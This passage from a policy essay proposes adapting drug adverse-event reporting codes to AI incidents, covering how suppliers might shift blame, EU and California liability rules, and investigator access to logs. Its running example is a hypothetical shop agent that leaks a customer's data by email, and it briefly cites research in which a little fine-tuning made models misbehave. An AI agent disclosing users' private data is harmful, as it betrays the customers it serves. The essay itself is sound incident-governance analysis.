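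It is sensible for analysts to publish counts both with and without concomitant drugs. A signal that appears only when concomitant drugs are included may be a reaction that reporters don't recognise, or it may reflect who takes the drug. Someone has to read the reports to find out which.

### When the reporter supplies one of the components

Most errors in the drug codes are probably honest mistakes. A doctor may prefer not to dwell on her own prescribing mistake, but she rarely gains anything by blaming one manufacturer instead of another. By contrast, information about AI incidents often comes from a company whose own component was involved. For example, OpenAI described its own GPT-4o update, and xAI described Grok's remarks on South Africa.

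In the furniture shop's leak, three parties could report, and each could choose roles that suit it:

| Component | Customer's report | Shop's report | Developer's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent as a whole | Suspect | No entry | No entry |
| Base model | No opinion | Suspect | Concomitant |
| Shop's fine-tuning | No opinion | Concomitant | Suspect |
| Email tool | No opinion | Concomitant | Suspect |
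| Customer's message | No opinion | Suspect | Concomitant |

Nobody has to lie to produce this table. The shop can argue that a better model wouldn't have copied a bad habit from old conversations, and that the customer asked for an email to a third party. The developer can point out that its model worked well until the shop changed it. Either company could blame the customer, who probably won't see the report and has no logs to dispute it with.

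The role "concomitant" can mislead readers when a component's supplier assigns it. In a drug report, it means only that nobody suspects the product, but a reader of "base model: concomitant" in a developer's report could think the model had been cleared. A concomitant role should count as "not examined" unless its evidence mark is "documented" or "tested", and a tested entry should name the comparison, such as 200 runs with another model.

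The other codes can also be misused. A company whose component would otherwise be the only suspect can code it as "interacting" to share the blame. A company that dislikes a customer's request can label it hostile. "Absent though intended" may even discourage careful record-keeping, because the evidence for it is a written policy, and a company without one can't be shown to have broken it.

### Who answers for a modified model

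The law partly determines what a company could lose from a role code, and it has its own tests for who is responsible after someone modifies a model.

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider itself, with duties limited to the modification. In July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission suggested that this happens only when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The shop's fine-tuning on a few thousand conversations would use a tiny fraction of that, so the developer would remain the model's only provider.

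Computing power is a poor guide to behavior, though. Betley and colleagues changed how models behaved with a little fine-tuning on insecure code. A role code could record such fine-tuning as suspect even if the law still treated the developer as the only provider. For high-risk systems, the AI Act transfers the provider's duties to a deployer that substantially modifies the system or puts its own name on it, regardless of computing power.

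The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with compensation. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control is liable as a manufacturer, unless the defect is in a part that the modification didn't affect. If two companies are liable for the same harm, the injured person can claim the full amount from either. (A breach of privacy alone falls outside the directive, so the shop's leak would be a matter for data protection law.)

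The directive could also give a company more reason to code the user's input as suspect than to code another firm's tool that way. A company can't reduce what it owes an injured person by showing that another company's product contributed, although it may be able to recover some of the money from that company later. But a court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was at fault.

In the United States, much of the relevant law comes from the states. California's law on the most advanced models counts the computing power a developer uses for later fine-tuning when determining whether a model is covered, but it doesn't set a share at which responsibility passes to another company. Since January 2026, another California law, AB 316, has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They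 can still dispute causing the harm or argue that others were at fault, so lawyers will still want to know which component did what.

### Keeping every assessment

An AI scheme could borrow the drug-reporting rule that a company can't remove a reporter's suspicion. If a customer suspected the agent, the shop and the developer could add their own views but not change the customer's entry. Each reporter could revise only its own view. OpenAI's revised account of GPT-4o would then have been stored alongside the original.

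This rule is open to abuse when every party has something at stake. If anyone can add a suspicion and nobody can remove it, the developer can name the shop's system prompt as a suspect in every report without penalty. In the leak, the base model, the fine-tuning, the email tool and the customer's message would all become suspects. Drug rules limit this problem by keeping the sender's opinions out of the role field, so a company that suspects a competitor's drug has to say so in the assessment fields.

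An AI report could do the same, with one more field to record the assessor's connection to the component. For the leak, part of it might look like this:

| Component | Assessor | Connection | Method | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Shop | Rents it | Read the conversation | Suspect |
| Base model | Developer | Supplies it | 200 runs with another model | Concomitant |
| Fine-tuning | Shop | Carried it out | None | Concomitant |
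| Fine-tuning | Developer | None | 200 runs with the parent model | Suspect |
| Fine-tuning | Outside investigator | None | Four sets of runs | Interacting with the email tool |

The connection helps a reader decide how much weight to give each judgment. A developer is more convincing when it suspects its own model than when it suspects the shop's prompt, because blaming its own model may cost it money. The field wouldn't show every interest. For example, the developer has no connection to the shop's fine-tuning, but it benefits if people blame the fine-tuning instead of its model.

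Analysts could then make two counts of suspects, as with the antidepressants. The broad count would include every component that anyone suspected. The narrow count would include only components that a test implicated or that someone other than a rival supplier suspected. If a combination appears only in the broad count, the suspicion may be tactical.

Parties with an interest should still be allowed to report. Drug companies must treat reports they receive through lawsuits as unprompted, even though the lawyers want compensation. Each report identifies its source, so an analyst can set such reports aside, which would have helped with the 600 similar reports about cerivastatin from one law firm.

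Companies also need some assurance that honest coding won't be treated as an admission that their product caused harm. Under American drug regulations, reporting an adverse event is not an admission that the company's drug caused it, and the company may deny that it did. An AI scheme could include the same disclaimer, although it wouldn't stop a court from looking at the logs behind the report.

### Investigators with access to the logs

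Parallel assessments can record a disagreement, but settling it may require someone who can examine both sides. In the German studies, staff of the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices partly filled that role. They could read the full text of each report, while the public sees only less detailed data because the reports contain private medical information. The staff probably learned much from the written accounts that they could not have learned from the codes.

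AI incident reports could use the same two levels of access. An authority or an approved investigator would see the conversations, prompts and change logs, while the public would see only the codes with their evidence marks. That would answer the objection that publishing a system prompt or a filter's design helps competitors and attackers.

What an investigator can examine can depend on who appoints them. The outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face break-in worked within limits set by OpenAI. In the shop's case, an investigator invited by the developer could test the model but might never see the email tool's settings, while one invited by the shop could see the settings but might be unable to test the model. An authority with legal powers could obtain access to both. Without such an authority, the contract between the developer and the shop could provide for access. The European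 Medicines Agency already expects companies that jointly market a drug to agree in their contracts how and by when they will exchange safety information.

A contract for AI could specify which logs each company keeps, for how long, and who may read them after an incident. The companies should agree on this before anything goes wrong, when neither knows whose mistakes the logs will show.

Investigators can't examine every case. Dubrall and colleagues read 1,342 reports to find 206 in which an interaction was at least possible, after software had already discarded most of the original set. For minor AI incidents, the parties' own judgments will usually be the only ones available. Outside investigations should focus on severe cases and on combinations that recur in reports from different companies.
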